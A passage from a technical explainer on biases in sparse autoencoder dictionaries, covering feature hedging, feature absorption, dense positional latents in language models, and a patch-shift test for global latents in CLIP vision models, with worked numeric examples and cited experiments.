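| Tokens covered | Size on each token | Total squared size | Saving in the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 12.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 9 |
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 4 |
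| 64 | 0.5 | 16 | 0 |

So at equal energy, an L1 penalty does favour the more local feature. It is an open question whether real global features are weaker on each token than local ones. They might be, because attention can average over many tokens, so a network can recover a weak but consistent signal without a strong copy of it on each one. But Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding text accounts for up to 80% of a vector's variance, which suggests that contextual information is strong as a whole. It could still consist of many features that are each faint. Settling the question would require measuring the size of known features against the number of tokens they span.

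Gaps in a latent's activity need a similar condition. If the strength of a topic's direction in the activations varies between 0.3 and 0.7 over a text and the threshold is 0.5, the topic's latent will switch on and off. The switching should follow that strength, though it may look arbitrary. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations with labelled examples, could estimate the strength at each token.

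### Latents for combinations

A rare feature can lose its latent under an L1 penalty even if it is strong. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, considers two common features that often occur together, a third that is rare, and an SAE with three latents. The SAE may do better with one latent for the first feature alone, one for the second alone and one for both together than with one latent per feature. The rare feature then has no latent.

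Till makes the argument without numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. If the two common features are perpendicular and have size 1, separate latents need a total activation of 2 on a token with both, before shrinkage. A single latent pointing halfway between them needs only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. With shrinkage included, the combined latent lowers the loss by $0.586\lambda - \lambda^2/4$ on each such token. If $\lambda = 0.1$ and the features co-occur on 5% of tokens, the average reduction is about 0.0028 per token. A latent for a rare feature, also of size 1, lowers the average loss by $0.95^2 p$, where $p$ is the fraction of tokens on which the feature appears. The combined latent therefore lowers the loss more when the rare feature appears on fewer than about 0.3% of tokens.

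Adding latents may not recover the rare feature. If the two common features occur in varying proportions, the SAE can use the extra latents for more mixtures of them, much as it can cover a curved feature with more pieces. Till suggests this could explain why Bricken and colleagues found many latents for "the" in particular contexts. The network may have one feature for the word and one for each subject, which only the SAE combines.

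Faint features can also pass the threshold by being combined with stronger ones. Suppose "the" has size 3, a physics topic has size 0.4, and $\lambda = 1$. A separate latent for the topic would not reduce the loss. A latent for "the" in physics text encodes a vector of length $\sqrt{3^2+0.4^2} \approx 3.03$, so compared with a latent for "the" alone, it raises the penalty by only 0.03 and lowers the squared error by 0.16. The combination is worth including if the dictionary has room for it, and the same holds for physics with "of", "is" and every other common word. A topic that covers whole documents could then appear in the dictionary only as a set of latents that are each active on one word. This account would predict the hundreds of latents for "the", though they could also reflect fine distinctions that the network itself makes.

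With unlimited width, the splitting has no natural stopping point. Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary can then have a separate latent for every direction from the decoder's constant offset to a data point. A wider dictionary therefore doesn't necessarily match the network's own features more closely.

### Feature hedging

The last section showed that a latent can lower the loss by pointing between two features. This is called feature hedging when one of the features has no latent of its own. The reconstruction loss causes hedging, which would occur even without a sparsity penalty.

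The simplest case is a hierarchy, where a child feature such as "labrador" never occurs without its parent, "dog". In this example, both features have size 1 and their directions are perpendicular. The child is present on 30% of the tokens where the parent is, and only the parent has a latent. If the latent's direction is exactly the parent's, the squared error is 1 whenever the child is present, which averages to 0.30 over the tokens where the parent is present.

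Now add $w$ times the child's direction to the latent's decoder direction and keep its activation at 1. The latent then adds a little "labrador" to every dog. The average squared error per firing is

$$0.7\,w^2 + 0.3\,(1-w)^2$$

The error is smallest at $w = 0.3$, where it equals $0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21$. The mixture is slightly wrong on every token, but squared error penalises one large miss more than several small ones. In general, if the child appears on a share $q$ of the parent's firings, the best direction includes the child with weight $q$, and the error falls from $q$ to $q(1-q)$. If the encoder can also respond more strongly when the child is present, the best weight in this example rises to 0.37 and the error falls to 0.19. Hedging therefore distorts the encoder as well as the decoder.

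Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, tested this with an SAE that had a single latent. Their artificial activations had 50 dimensions and contained two perpendicular features of size 1. They changed only how the features occurred together:

- **Independent.** The latent learned the more frequent feature cleanly. The decoder's constant offset absorbed the other one at a strength of 0.2, equal to its frequency.
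- **Parent and child.** The child appeared on a fifth of the parent's firings. The latent included it at about a quarter of the parent's strength in both the encoder and the decoder, close to the 0.24 that the calculation above gives for this case. Raising the L1 penalty didn't help, because mixing in the child doesn't make the latent fire on any extra tokens.
- **Positively correlated.** The second feature could also occur without the first, but it was twice as likely to appear when the first was present. The latent mixed in some of it when the penalty was weak, and learned the first feature cleanly when the penalty was a hundred times stronger.
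- **Negatively correlated.** The latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty made no difference.

An SAE with one latent per feature learned the correlated and anti-correlated pairs correctly. So correlation alone doesn't cause hedging, which also requires the SAE to have fewer latents than there are features.

Dorrell's analysis helps identify which features an SAE can leave out without distorting the others. If, for each latent, a missing feature varies over a wide enough range while that latent is inactive, the best dictionary can ignore the feature. This can happen with a rare feature unrelated to anything in the dictionary. If the missing feature occurs only when a certain latent is active, the best dictionary has to include some of it in that latent's direction. For example, if the dictionary has a latent for dogs but leaves out a particular breed,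 the dog latent's direction will include some of that breed's.

#### Hedging in language models

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language model SAEs by adding latents. They trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, then made a copy of each with 64 extra latents and trained both versions on another 250 million. If an old latent had mixed in a feature that now has its own latent, its decoder direction should shift along the new latents' directions. The hedging degree is the average size of this shift, minus the same quantity for 64 random directions.

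The hedging experiments used Gemma-2-2B, mostly at layer 12, with Llama 3.2 1B as a check. Across widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was far worse in the narrower dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it never reached zero, even at the largest width. L0 had much less influence, though BatchTopK SAEs with a very low L0 hedged somewhat more. BatchTopK SAEs also hedged more than those with an L1 penalty. That would fit the artificial tests, where a strong penalty prevented hedging between positively correlated features.

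In one case, a single latent was added to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent responded where HTML code loads CSS files, which set the appearance of web pages. The old latent that lost the most of this new direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in links to CSS and other files. It had evidently been representing part of the CSS feature as well as its own.

The hedging degree is indirect evidence of hedging, because an old latent could also shift when a new one takes over part of its range, as happens when an SAE divides a curved feature more finely. But the effect of width is large and matches the artificial tests, and the CSS case shows the kind of parent and child that the theory describes.

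### Feature absorption

A wide dictionary can give the parent and the child a latent each, which removes the reason for hedging. The sparsity limit then causes a different distortion, which *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named feature absorption. The paper uses the example of the word "short", which always comes with the feature "starts with S".

The natural code for "short" uses two latents, one for the word and one for its first letter. The SAE can instead add the "starts with S" direction to the decoder direction of the "short" latent and leave the letter latent inactive on that word. The reconstruction is just as accurate but uses one active latent instead of two.

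Their proof uses a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 for the degree of absorption. Let $\mathbf{f}_1$ be the parent and $\mathbf{f}_2$ the child, perpendicular and both of size 1. The parent's encoder weights are $\mathbf{f}_1 - \delta\mathbf{f}_2$ and the child's decoder direction is $\mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\mathbf{f}_1$. When both features are present, the parent latent has activation $1-\delta$, the child latent has activation 1, and the copy is

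$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{f}_1 + (\mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\,\mathbf{f}_1) = \mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2$$

Reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, but the total activation is $2-\delta$, so the L1 penalty is lowest at full absorption. In the proof, the child's decoder direction can grow longer than 1, which isn't possible in many SAEs. Rescaling it to length 1 makes the benefit smaller, but the total activation still falls from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41).

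In a test with four artificial features and four latents, the SAE learned all four features correctly when they were independent. When one feature (the child) could occur only together with another (the parent), the parent's latent did not activate on inputs containing both. This effect, called absorption, was partial in two variations of the test. When the parent's size varied, its latent activated at 0.22 instead of 1 on an input with both features. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent activated at 0.67.

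#### The first-letter experiments

To look for absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts asking for the first letter of a word. Spelling suits this test because the right answer is always known. They trained linear probes to read the first letter from the activations and compared them with latents from Gemma Scope SAEs of two widths, roughly 16,000 and 65,000. For each letter, they took the latent whose encoder weights were closest to the probe. None of the SAEs classified first letters as well as the probes. At low L0, the latents were usually right when active but failed to activate on many words with their letter, while at high L0 they activated on more of those words but also on words starting with other letters.

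At layer 3, latent 6510 in one of the narrower SAEs looks like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It does not activate on "short", although the model can spell the word and the probe classifies it correctly. Latent 1085 activates instead, as it does on variants such as "SHORT". Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But its activation on "short" is about five times as strong as a typical activation of latent 6510, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

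Zeroing latent 1085 on "short" reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the model was getting the letter from this latent.

They then counted such cases. A token counts as absorbed if the probe classifies it correctly, all the main latents for its letter are inactive, and one other latent aligned with the probe has by far the largest effect on the answer. The share of absorbed tokens was higher in SAEs with greater width or lower L0. Absorption also occurred in SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, with both L1 and TopK training. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent is only weakened.

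First letters are also an extreme case, since a word's spelling always fixes its first letter. For looser hierarchies, the artificial tests suggest partial absorption, which is harder to notice. A general latent should be least reliable on common words, because under the energy argument the most frequent children get their own latents first.

Dorrell reaches the same result by a different argument. In an optimal L1 dictionary, no latent may be active only while another one is. "Dog" and "labrador" can't both survive as nested latents unless their directions coincide. The dictionary has to replace them with mutually exclusive categories such as "labrador" and "any other dog". Among 3,700 sufficiently active latents in an SAE for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, no pair broke the corresponding mathematical condition. Some pairs did break it on French and German Wikipedia and on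 code, so the test can detect violations, and a dictionary can lose this structure on unfamiliar text.

### When a general latent costs less

Sparsity doesn't always favour the specific feature. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares using one general latent with using several specific ones when several children of the same parent are present at once. It uses an L0 penalty, which adds $\lambda$ to the loss for each active latent, however strongly it activates.

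In their model, each child is the parent's direction plus a perpendicular part of length $\alpha$ that is unique to the child. Suppose $c$ children are active on one input. Coding each child separately is exact and costs $\lambda c$. A single parent latent costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 c$. The parent latent is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 c}{c-1}$$

With two active children the threshold is $2\alpha^2$, and with five it is $1.25\alpha^2$. With only one, the parent latent is never the better choice, because either option uses one latent and the child latent reconstructs the vector exactly. General latents should therefore have the best chance where a single vector contains several related concepts. The specific latent is probably better for a vector for the word "apple", but might not be for one that summarises a list of fruit.

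TopK SAEs trained on data from this model switched between the two codes close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. The evidence from public SAEs for Pythia-160M is less direct. Zhang and colleagues measured how much more closely the dictionary matched a parent's direction than its children's. Ranking word families by this difference gave roughly the order the theory predicts, with correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11 for families they had not used to choose the measure. However, they adopted this measure after finding that their preregistered one depended mostly on family size. The comparison also covers existing dictionaries, so it doesn't show that changing the sparsity limit would make a dictionary switch from specific to general latents.

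Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" for the switch to a parent latent, where the general direction replaces the specific ones. *A is for Absorption* uses the term for the opposite case, where a specific latent takes over from the general one.

### Opposite effects of width

Hedging and absorption can affect the same pair of features, depending on whether the dictionary has room for both:

| | Feature hedging | Feature absorption |
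|---|---|---|
| Main cause | reconstruction loss | sparsity limit |
| Latents | one feature has none | both features have one |
| Relation needed | any correlation | one feature occurs mostly or only with the other |
| General latent | includes part of the specific feature | goes silent on some of its cases |
| Encoder and decoder | distorted alike | distorted differently |
| Wider dictionary | less hedging | more absorption |

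A narrow dictionary tends to have general latents with traces of specific features mixed in. A wide one has more of the specific features, but its general latents fail to fire on some inputs where the general feature is present. Two people could therefore train SAEs on the same layer and reach opposite conclusions about whether they favour global or local features, because they chose different widths.

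Even very wide dictionaries lack latents for some features, and Chanin and colleagues argue in the hedging paper that nearly every feature is correlated with at least one other. If so, ordinary dictionaries of any width have both absorption and hedging. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their narrow inner dictionaries make hedging worse.

Reconstruction loss is a poor measure of how serious either problem is, because absorption leaves it unchanged and hedging lowers it. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, where about two-thirds of the artificial features belong to hierarchies, Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best despite reconstructing the activations poorly. SAEs that choose latents one at a time, each to reduce the error left by the previous ones, reconstructed the activations better but did not learn the true features. They lowered the loss by exploiting the overlap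 between feature directions.

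## Testing a language-model dictionary

These distortions don't show up in reconstruction loss, so checking a dictionary for bias means looking at when its latents fire. Four measurements cover most of what matters for text: how often each latent fires, how long it stays active, how much of its firing the last few tokens explain, and whether its firing varies with token position. These measurements describe the dictionary, but they don't show whether a pattern comes from the SAE, the model or the text. Finding that out also requires comparison dictionaries, such as SAEs trained on randomised models.

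### Frequency

To test a dictionary, one can run the language model on text the SAE has not seen, keep the tokens in order, and count the share of tokens on which each latent is active. These frequencies differ by factors of thousands, so a histogram of them needs a logarithmic axis. Measuring rare latents also requires a lot of text. A latent that fires on one token in a million fires about 100 times in 100 million tokens, the amount Sun and colleagues used for the SAEs they trained themselves.

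Very weak activations may be noise. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) recommend setting a minimum activation, because a weak activation usually means that the vector barely resembles the latent's encoder weights.

### Extent

To measure extent, take every token on which latent $i$ is active and check whether it is active again $\tau$ tokens later in the same text:

$$E_i(\tau) = \Pr\big[z_i^{(t+\tau)} > 0 \;\big|\; z_i^{(t)} > 0\big]$$

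If a latent's firings were independent of one another, $E_i(\tau)$ would equal its frequency.

Suppose the test set has 1,000 texts of 500 tokens each. A cooking latent fires on 400 tokens, spread evenly, in each of five recipes. A latent for the word "also" fires twice in every text. Both fire 2,000 times in 500,000 tokens, so both have a frequency of 0.4% and a histogram can't separate them. But 50 tokens after a firing, the cooking latent is active about 80% of the time and the "also" latent about 0.2% of the time. A latent for phone numbers, each five tokens long, shows why one value of $\tau$ is not enough:

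| Latent | Texts | Firings per text | Frequency | Active 1 token later | Active 50 tokens later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooking | 5 | 400 | 0.4% | 80% | 80% |
| "also" | 1,000 | 2 | 0.4% | 0% | 0.2% |
| phone numbers | 400 | 5 in a row | 0.4% | 80% | 0% |

Some persistence comes only from the coherence of individual sentences. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, controlled for this by joining sentences from different documents, which keeps each sentence intact but breaks the thread of the document. They measured the strength of the latent's direction in the activations, $p_i^{(t)} = \mathbf{d}_i^\top \mathbf{x}^{(t)}$, instead of whether the latent fires:

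$$R_i(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p_i^{(t+\tau)} \mid z_i^{(t)}>0\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[p_i\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[p_i^{(t)} \mid z_i^{(t)}>0\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[p_i\big]}$$

If the strength averages 1 over all text, 5 where the latent fires and 3 ten tokens later, then $R_i(10)$ is 0.5.

Luo and colleagues applied this to BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. In both models and both types of SAE, the strength faded more slowly in real documents than in the control, though the rate varied widely between latents. Standard SAEs therefore learn some directions that persist through a document. Adding a latent's earlier activations, with fitted weights, also improved the reconstruction of later tokens, while adding activations from unrelated documents did not, so the SAEs' errors evidently contained some persistent information.

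Computing both measures for the same latent is useful. If $R$ stays high while $E$ drops, the direction is still present but the latent has switched off, which a sparsity threshold would cause. However, other features that overlap with the direction could also keep $R$ high.

### Dependence on the last few tokens

Dooms and Wilhelm take the text that activates a latent most strongly and run the model on only its last token, then its last two, and so on. They record the shortest ending that activates the latent and the shortest that brings it within 90% of its maximum. A latent that needs only one to three tokens depends on local context. A latent's strongest example may not be typical, so sampling weaker activations as well would make the test more representative.

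The test shows that a few tokens are enough to activate the latent, but not that the latent represents those tokens. An "animal" latent would probably fire on the word "dog" by itself. So it also helps to check which tokens a latent fires on in ordinary text, and what share of their occurrences activate it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses a similar measure, the share of a latent's total activation that comes from its top 30 tokens. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of the highest-ranked candidates for reasoning features got more than half their activation from those tokens.

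Counts of single-token latents depend heavily on the criterion. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined each latent's 20 strongest activations. They required the second-strongest to be at most 70% of the strongest, and the same complete word to account for at least 12 of the 20. In the 12 public SAEs they used for GPT-2 small, one per layer, 364 latents passed, 91% of them in the first layer. With slightly looser thresholds and word fragments allowed, 7,171 passed.

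Cho and colleagues give these counts as 1.48% and 29.2%, but they divide the total from all 12 dictionaries by the width of one dictionary. The counts are 0.12% and 2.4% of all 294,912 latents. The stricter rule may exclude some obvious cases, because a latent that responds equally strongly to every occurrence of one word has no gap between its top two activations.

### Position

The test computes each latent's rank correlations with sentence, paragraph and text boundaries, as described in the first section. Sun and colleagues did this on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. They used the direction's strength rather than the latent's activation, because the activation is zero wherever it falls below the threshold, even if the direction still encodes position there.

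A rank correlation detects only a steady rise or fall. A latent that fires only from the 500th to the 550th token of a 1,024-token text would score close to zero, even though position completely determines when it fires. Such latents occur in the SAEs that *understanding positional features in layer 0 saes* examines. Those SAEs are trained on GPT-2 small, which itself adds a learned position vector to every token. A test can detect these latents by grouping each latent's activations by position and calculating how much of their variance lies between the groups.

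A token's position can distort the other measurements. A latent that responds to distance from the start of a text may fire on many consecutive tokens and look like a topic latent. Cutting a text to its last token also moves that token to the start, so a latent that fires only late in a text would stop firing and seem to depend on a long context. The post *Tokenized SAEs*, a longer account of Dooms and Wilhelm's work, warns about this problem.

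### Common word sequences as an imbalanced training set

Dooms and Wilhelm argue that SAEs learn mostly local features because short token sequences, or n-grams, recur constantly in the training data, while a particular long context hardly ever does. In OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, about 2,000 n-grams could outnumber an arbitrary n-gram by more than a million to one. In a language model that reads from left to right, a token's vector depends only on that token and those before it. A given token therefore has the same vector whenever it starts a training text, and the second token's vector is the same whenever the first two tokens are the same.

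In texts of 256 tokens, only about one vector in 256 belongs to a token with nothing before it, so exact repetition can't be the whole explanation. For the argument to hold, vectors deep in a text must also resemble those of their last few tokens, and Dooms and Wilhelm found that they do. In GPT-2 small, the vector computed from the last three tokens alone generally had a high cosine similarity to the one computed from the full text. They also compared vectors from about 38,000 prompts with the vector for each word in the vocabulary by itself. In every model and layer they tested, the closest match was the prompt's own last token, or a near-identical one, more than 20% of the time.

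This is compatible with Lubana and colleagues' finding that the preceding text explains much of a vector's variance, because that text includes the two tokens just before. Anything that all vectors have in common also raises their cosine similarity. The *Tokenized SAEs* post adds that the last few tokens approximate the vector well only in squared error, and that the model predicts much worse from the approximation. But the SAE minimises squared error. By the energy argument, local context is both frequent and strong, so the loss rewards encoding it, even if the model's predictions depend on other information.

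### How much of the dictionary single tokens explain

The main test used Joseph Bloom's public SAEs for GPT-2 small, from the same family that Cho and colleagues studied. Dooms and Wilhelm fed the model individual tokens and measured how well the SAEs reconstructed the resulting vectors at layers 5, 8 and 11. Reconstruction error was lower for more frequent tokens. The trend was weaker for pairs of tokens, perhaps because common pairs consist of common words that the SAE already reconstructs well. Fewer latents fired on common n-grams than on rare ones, as one would expect if the SAE had latents dedicated to the common ones.

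At layer 8, 76% of latents fired on at least one token given by itself. For 39% of these, the token that activated the latent most strongly correctly predicted what the latent fired on in longer text, and for 66% at least one of the activating tokens did. Overall, Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of latents reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. A minority of latents responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these latents seemed to have more interesting meanings.

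The estimates probably overstate how many latents are purely local, because a latent for a concept can also respond to a single word. When Dooms and Wilhelm described the first 21 latents at layer 8 by hand, they classed "weeks/months/years" as a collection of single tokens, though it could equally represent units of time. Still, several others responded to just one word, such as "told" or "example".

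They conclude that frequency leads SAEs to favour local context over global context, the reverse of the usual claim, because any particular phrase is far more common than any particular document-level situation. Both claims assume that SAEs prefer frequent features, but they differ on which features are frequent. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) and *Beyond Token Scale* also describe standard SAEs as favouring local or surface-level features, and propose training across neighbouring tokens or chunks instead.

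### What a per-token bias changed

If common tokens take up latents because they account for so much of the error, supplying them separately should free those latents for other features. Dooms and Wilhelm added a table with one learned vector $\mathbf{w}$ for each token in the vocabulary. The decoder adds the current token's vector to its output:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \mathbf{w}_{\text{token}(t)} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i^{(t)}\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

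The encoder stays the same. Each table entry starts as half the vector the model produces for its token alone. The table has a much higher learning rate than the rest of the SAE because each entry is updated only when its token occurs.

On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, SAEs with the table matched the reconstruction of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active latents. Across layers 5 to 11, they reached the ordinary SAEs' final reconstruction quality 6 to 10 times faster. In Pythia-1.4B, a larger model, replacing the original activations with the SAE's copy raised the model's prediction loss by less when the SAE had a table:

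| Layer of Pythia-1.4B | Rise in prediction loss, TopK | Rise in prediction loss, TopK with table |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% |

The table also changed the latents. In the layer-8 SAEs with a table, fewer than 5% of latents activated on any single token. In the test with shortened texts, more latents needed at least three tokens of context than in an ordinary SAE trained the same way. Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 latents from each of several SAEs, without knowing which SAE they came from, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). The table raised the average rating from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK SAEs and from 1.1 to 2.9 for ReLU SAEs. The sample is small, and weak baselines may account for part of the gain, since Bloom's public SAE scored 2.5 without a table.

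This is the strongest evidence in the study because changing the supposed cause produced the expected effect. It doesn't separate frequency from strength, though, since the table removes a part of the vector that is both common and large.

The table also makes the SAE much bigger, because it has an entry for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, while the SAEs had only 12,288 latents. A reader of the post asked whether an ordinary SAE with as many extra latents would do as well. The reply was that an SAE with about 6,000 latents and a table reconstructed better than an ordinary one with about 49,000. But that comparison used only 130 million training tokens, and the larger SAE was still improving slightly faster at the end. SAEs with a table also had 10% to 50% dead latents in layers 5 to 10, up to twice as many as ordinary TopK SAEs. Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss might reduce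 this, but Dooms and Wilhelm had not tried it.

### Dense latents and position

Sun and colleagues studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. They mainly used the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 latents per layer.

Most of these dense latents come in antipodal pairs, whose directions are nearly opposite. Sun and colleagues measured this by comparing each latent with every other latent. For each comparison, they multiplied the cosine similarity of the two latents' encoder weights by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, and they kept each latent's highest product as its score. Two exactly opposite latents score $(-1)\times(-1)=1$. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in TopK SAEs and in GPT-2.

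A pair represents one quantity that can be positive or negative. Since activations can't be negative, the SAE needs one latent for each sign. Dorrell shows that, under an L1 penalty, the best code for a single varying quantity uses two opposite latents, unless the quantity is at its minimum on more than half of the data, in which case one is enough. The pairing therefore comes from the SAE, even if the dense quantity comes from the model.

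Each pair should count as one feature in a frequency histogram. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, reports that the two latents in a pair never fire together, so if one fires on 45% of tokens and the other on 40%, the feature is active on 85%.

Some of the dense latents track position. Those that track distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph are prominent before layer 10, while those that track distance from the start of the text occur throughout the model. The sentence and paragraph groups are hard to tell apart by correlation, since full stops and line breaks tend to occur together. However, inserting artificial line breaks did not affect a paragraph latent at layer 5, so it seems to track real paragraphs rather than the line-break character.

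Other dense latents in the early layers respond to nouns, verbs and other words that carry meaning. Some near the output regulate how confident the model's prediction is, and others there promote words that start with a particular letter. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found.

The middle layers have dense latents that stay active over long stretches of text but seem to change their meaning from one text to the next. One pair of these latents switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one document, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one side of such a pair and asked another language model which latent's examples the new text resembled. For the 11 pairs with the strongest effects, the answer was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came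 from the same document, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other documents. These latents have a large extent but no fixed topic, so labels based on examples from many documents will be vague.

### Retraining without the dense subspace

To find out where dense latents come from, Sun and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on layer 25, the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, using a billion tokens. They then removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations and trained new SAEs on what was left. These had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAEs still had dense ones. The result held with 16,384 and with 32,768 latents. In the original SAEs, the number of dense latents levelled off early in training, so longer training doesn't seem likely to remove them.

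Sun and colleagues argue that dense latents come from the model, not the loss, because the SAE learns dense signals already present in the activations. The experiment rules out the idea that training produces some number of dense latents whatever the input. But an SAE would not be expected to learn a direction that is absent from its input, so the disappearance of the original latents doesn't show that they matched the model's own features. Sun and colleagues themselves suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features. The retraining also covered only layer 25, far from the early layers where sentence and paragraph latents are prominent.

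The evidence for position features is therefore mostly the correlations, but it is still the best evidence from language models that SAEs learn frequent position features. There is also a plausible reason for position features to be present in every vector. The reconstruction loss then explains why they get latents, because a direction that varies on nearly every token has a lot of energy.

### How both findings can hold

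Suppose position in the sentence varies around its average by about 1 on every token, "of" has size 4 on 2% of tokens, and a specialised topic has size 2 on 0.05% of tokens. These sizes are invented, but they show the order in which the loss would favour the three features:

| Feature | Calculation | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the sentence | 1 × 1² | 1 |
| The word "of" | 0.02 × 4² | 0.32 |
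| Specialised topic | 0.0005 × 2² | 0.002 |

A dictionary assigns latents to position first, then to words, then to topics. Because the model has only a few position features while English has thousands of common words and phrases, a dictionary can represent position with a handful of very active latents and still use most of its width for local context.

In layer 25, Sun and colleagues found 21 dense latents for initial letters, which they put at 20% of all dense latents. That implies about 105 dense latents in total, or 0.6% of the dictionary. Each fires on more than 10% of tokens, so together they supply more than ten active latents on an average token. Someone who samples latents at random from the dictionary will therefore rarely pick a dense one, while someone who looks at the latents active on a particular token will usually see several.

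The specialised topic may be active on every token of its documents, but it is less frequent overall than the other two features because those documents are rare. So a preference for frequent features can help a widespread feature that recurs in every text and work against one that is active throughout a few texts.

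## Testing a vision dictionary

For images, counting the patches on which each latent fires gives its frequency and extent. These counts don't measure the latent's information scope, Ro and colleagues' term for how much of the image it draws on. Measuring scope requires changing the image and seeing how the latent responds.

### CLS tokens and outlier tokens

Each patch token starts from its own square of the image, while the class token (CLS) starts from the same learned vector in every image. In many large models, a few patch tokens, called outlier tokens, develop far longer vectors than the rest.

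Outlier tokens mostly appear in plain background. In earlier experiments reviewed by Ro and colleagues, researchers trained simple classifiers on single tokens. The classifiers predicted a patch's position and pixels less accurately from outlier tokens than from ordinary ones, but they predicted what the image showed more accurately. The usual interpretation is that the network discards the content of patches it doesn't need and stores image-level information in their tokens instead.

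Definitions of an outlier vary. Ro and colleagues set a minimum vector length for each model, such as 60 for the smallest of their three CLIP models and 100 for the other two. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the longest 2% of patch vectors as outliers. A fixed percentage is easier to apply, but it selects some tokens even in a model that has no real outliers. Registers are extra tokens without image content that give the network somewhere else to store the information outliers hold, so fewer patches become outliers.

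### The Contextual Dependency Score

Ro and colleagues noticed that outlier tokens jump to different places when the image shifts by a single patch. They turned this instability into a test for individual latents, the Contextual Dependency Score (CDS), which works as follows:

1. Find the five images on which the latent is most active.
2. Resize each image so that it is one patch wider and taller than the model's grid. Take one crop from the top left and another from the bottom right. With a 14-by-14 grid, the crops share an area of 13 by 13 patches. The pixels in those patches are identical, and only their positions in the grid and the strip of patches around them differ.
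3. Run both crops through the model and the SAE, and record the latent's activation on every shared patch.
4. Divide each of the two activation maps by its total, so that it sums to 1. Then compute the earth mover's distance between them, which is the least work needed to turn one map into the other. Work here means the amount of activation moved times the distance in patches.
5. Divide by the diagonal of the shared area, which makes models with different grids comparable, and average over the five images.

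For latent $j$, a grid of $p \times p$ patches and a shift of one patch, this gives

$$\text{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{5\,(p-1)\sqrt{2}} \sum_{m=1}^{5} \text{EMD}\big(M_{j,1}^{(m)},\, M_{j,2}^{(m)}\big)$$

where $M_{j,1}^{(m)}$ and $M_{j,2}^{(m)}$ are the latent's two normalised maps for image $m$.

Suppose a latent fires on one patch in the first crop and on a patch six columns and eight rows away in the second. The activation has moved 10 patches, and the diagonal of the shared area is 18.4 patches, so the score for that image is 10/18.4, or 0.54. A latent for dogs' ears should fire on the same ears in both crops and score close to zero.

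### Results for three CLIP models

The test covered BatchTopK SAEs with $k = 30$, trained on patch tokens from the last layer of three CLIP models: CLIP-B/16, the larger CLIP-L/14, and CLIP-L/14-336px, a version of CLIP-L/14 for higher-resolution images. For each model, the histogram of scores had one big peak at low values and smaller peaks at higher values. Ro and colleagues set a threshold by eye between the big peak and the smaller ones, at 0.14 for CLIP-B/16, 0.20 for CLIP-L/14 and 0.13 for CLIP-L/14-336px, and treated the latents above it as global.

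| Model | Global-scope latents | Global group's activation: ordinary tokens | Outlier tokens | Local group's activation: ordinary tokens | Outlier tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 7,247 of 24,576 (29%) | 1.66 | 83.45 | 31.51 | 10.39 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 4,881 of 32,768 (15%) | 2.69 | 171.55 | 52.44 | 25.40 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | 10,445 of 32,768 (32%) | 8.94 | 173.65 | 50.89 | 89.31 |

Most latents in all three dictionaries are therefore local. The global ones respond far more strongly to outlier tokens than to ordinary ones. In the high-resolution model, the local group is also quite active on outlier tokens, possibly because some of its latents represent plain background, where outliers tend to appear.

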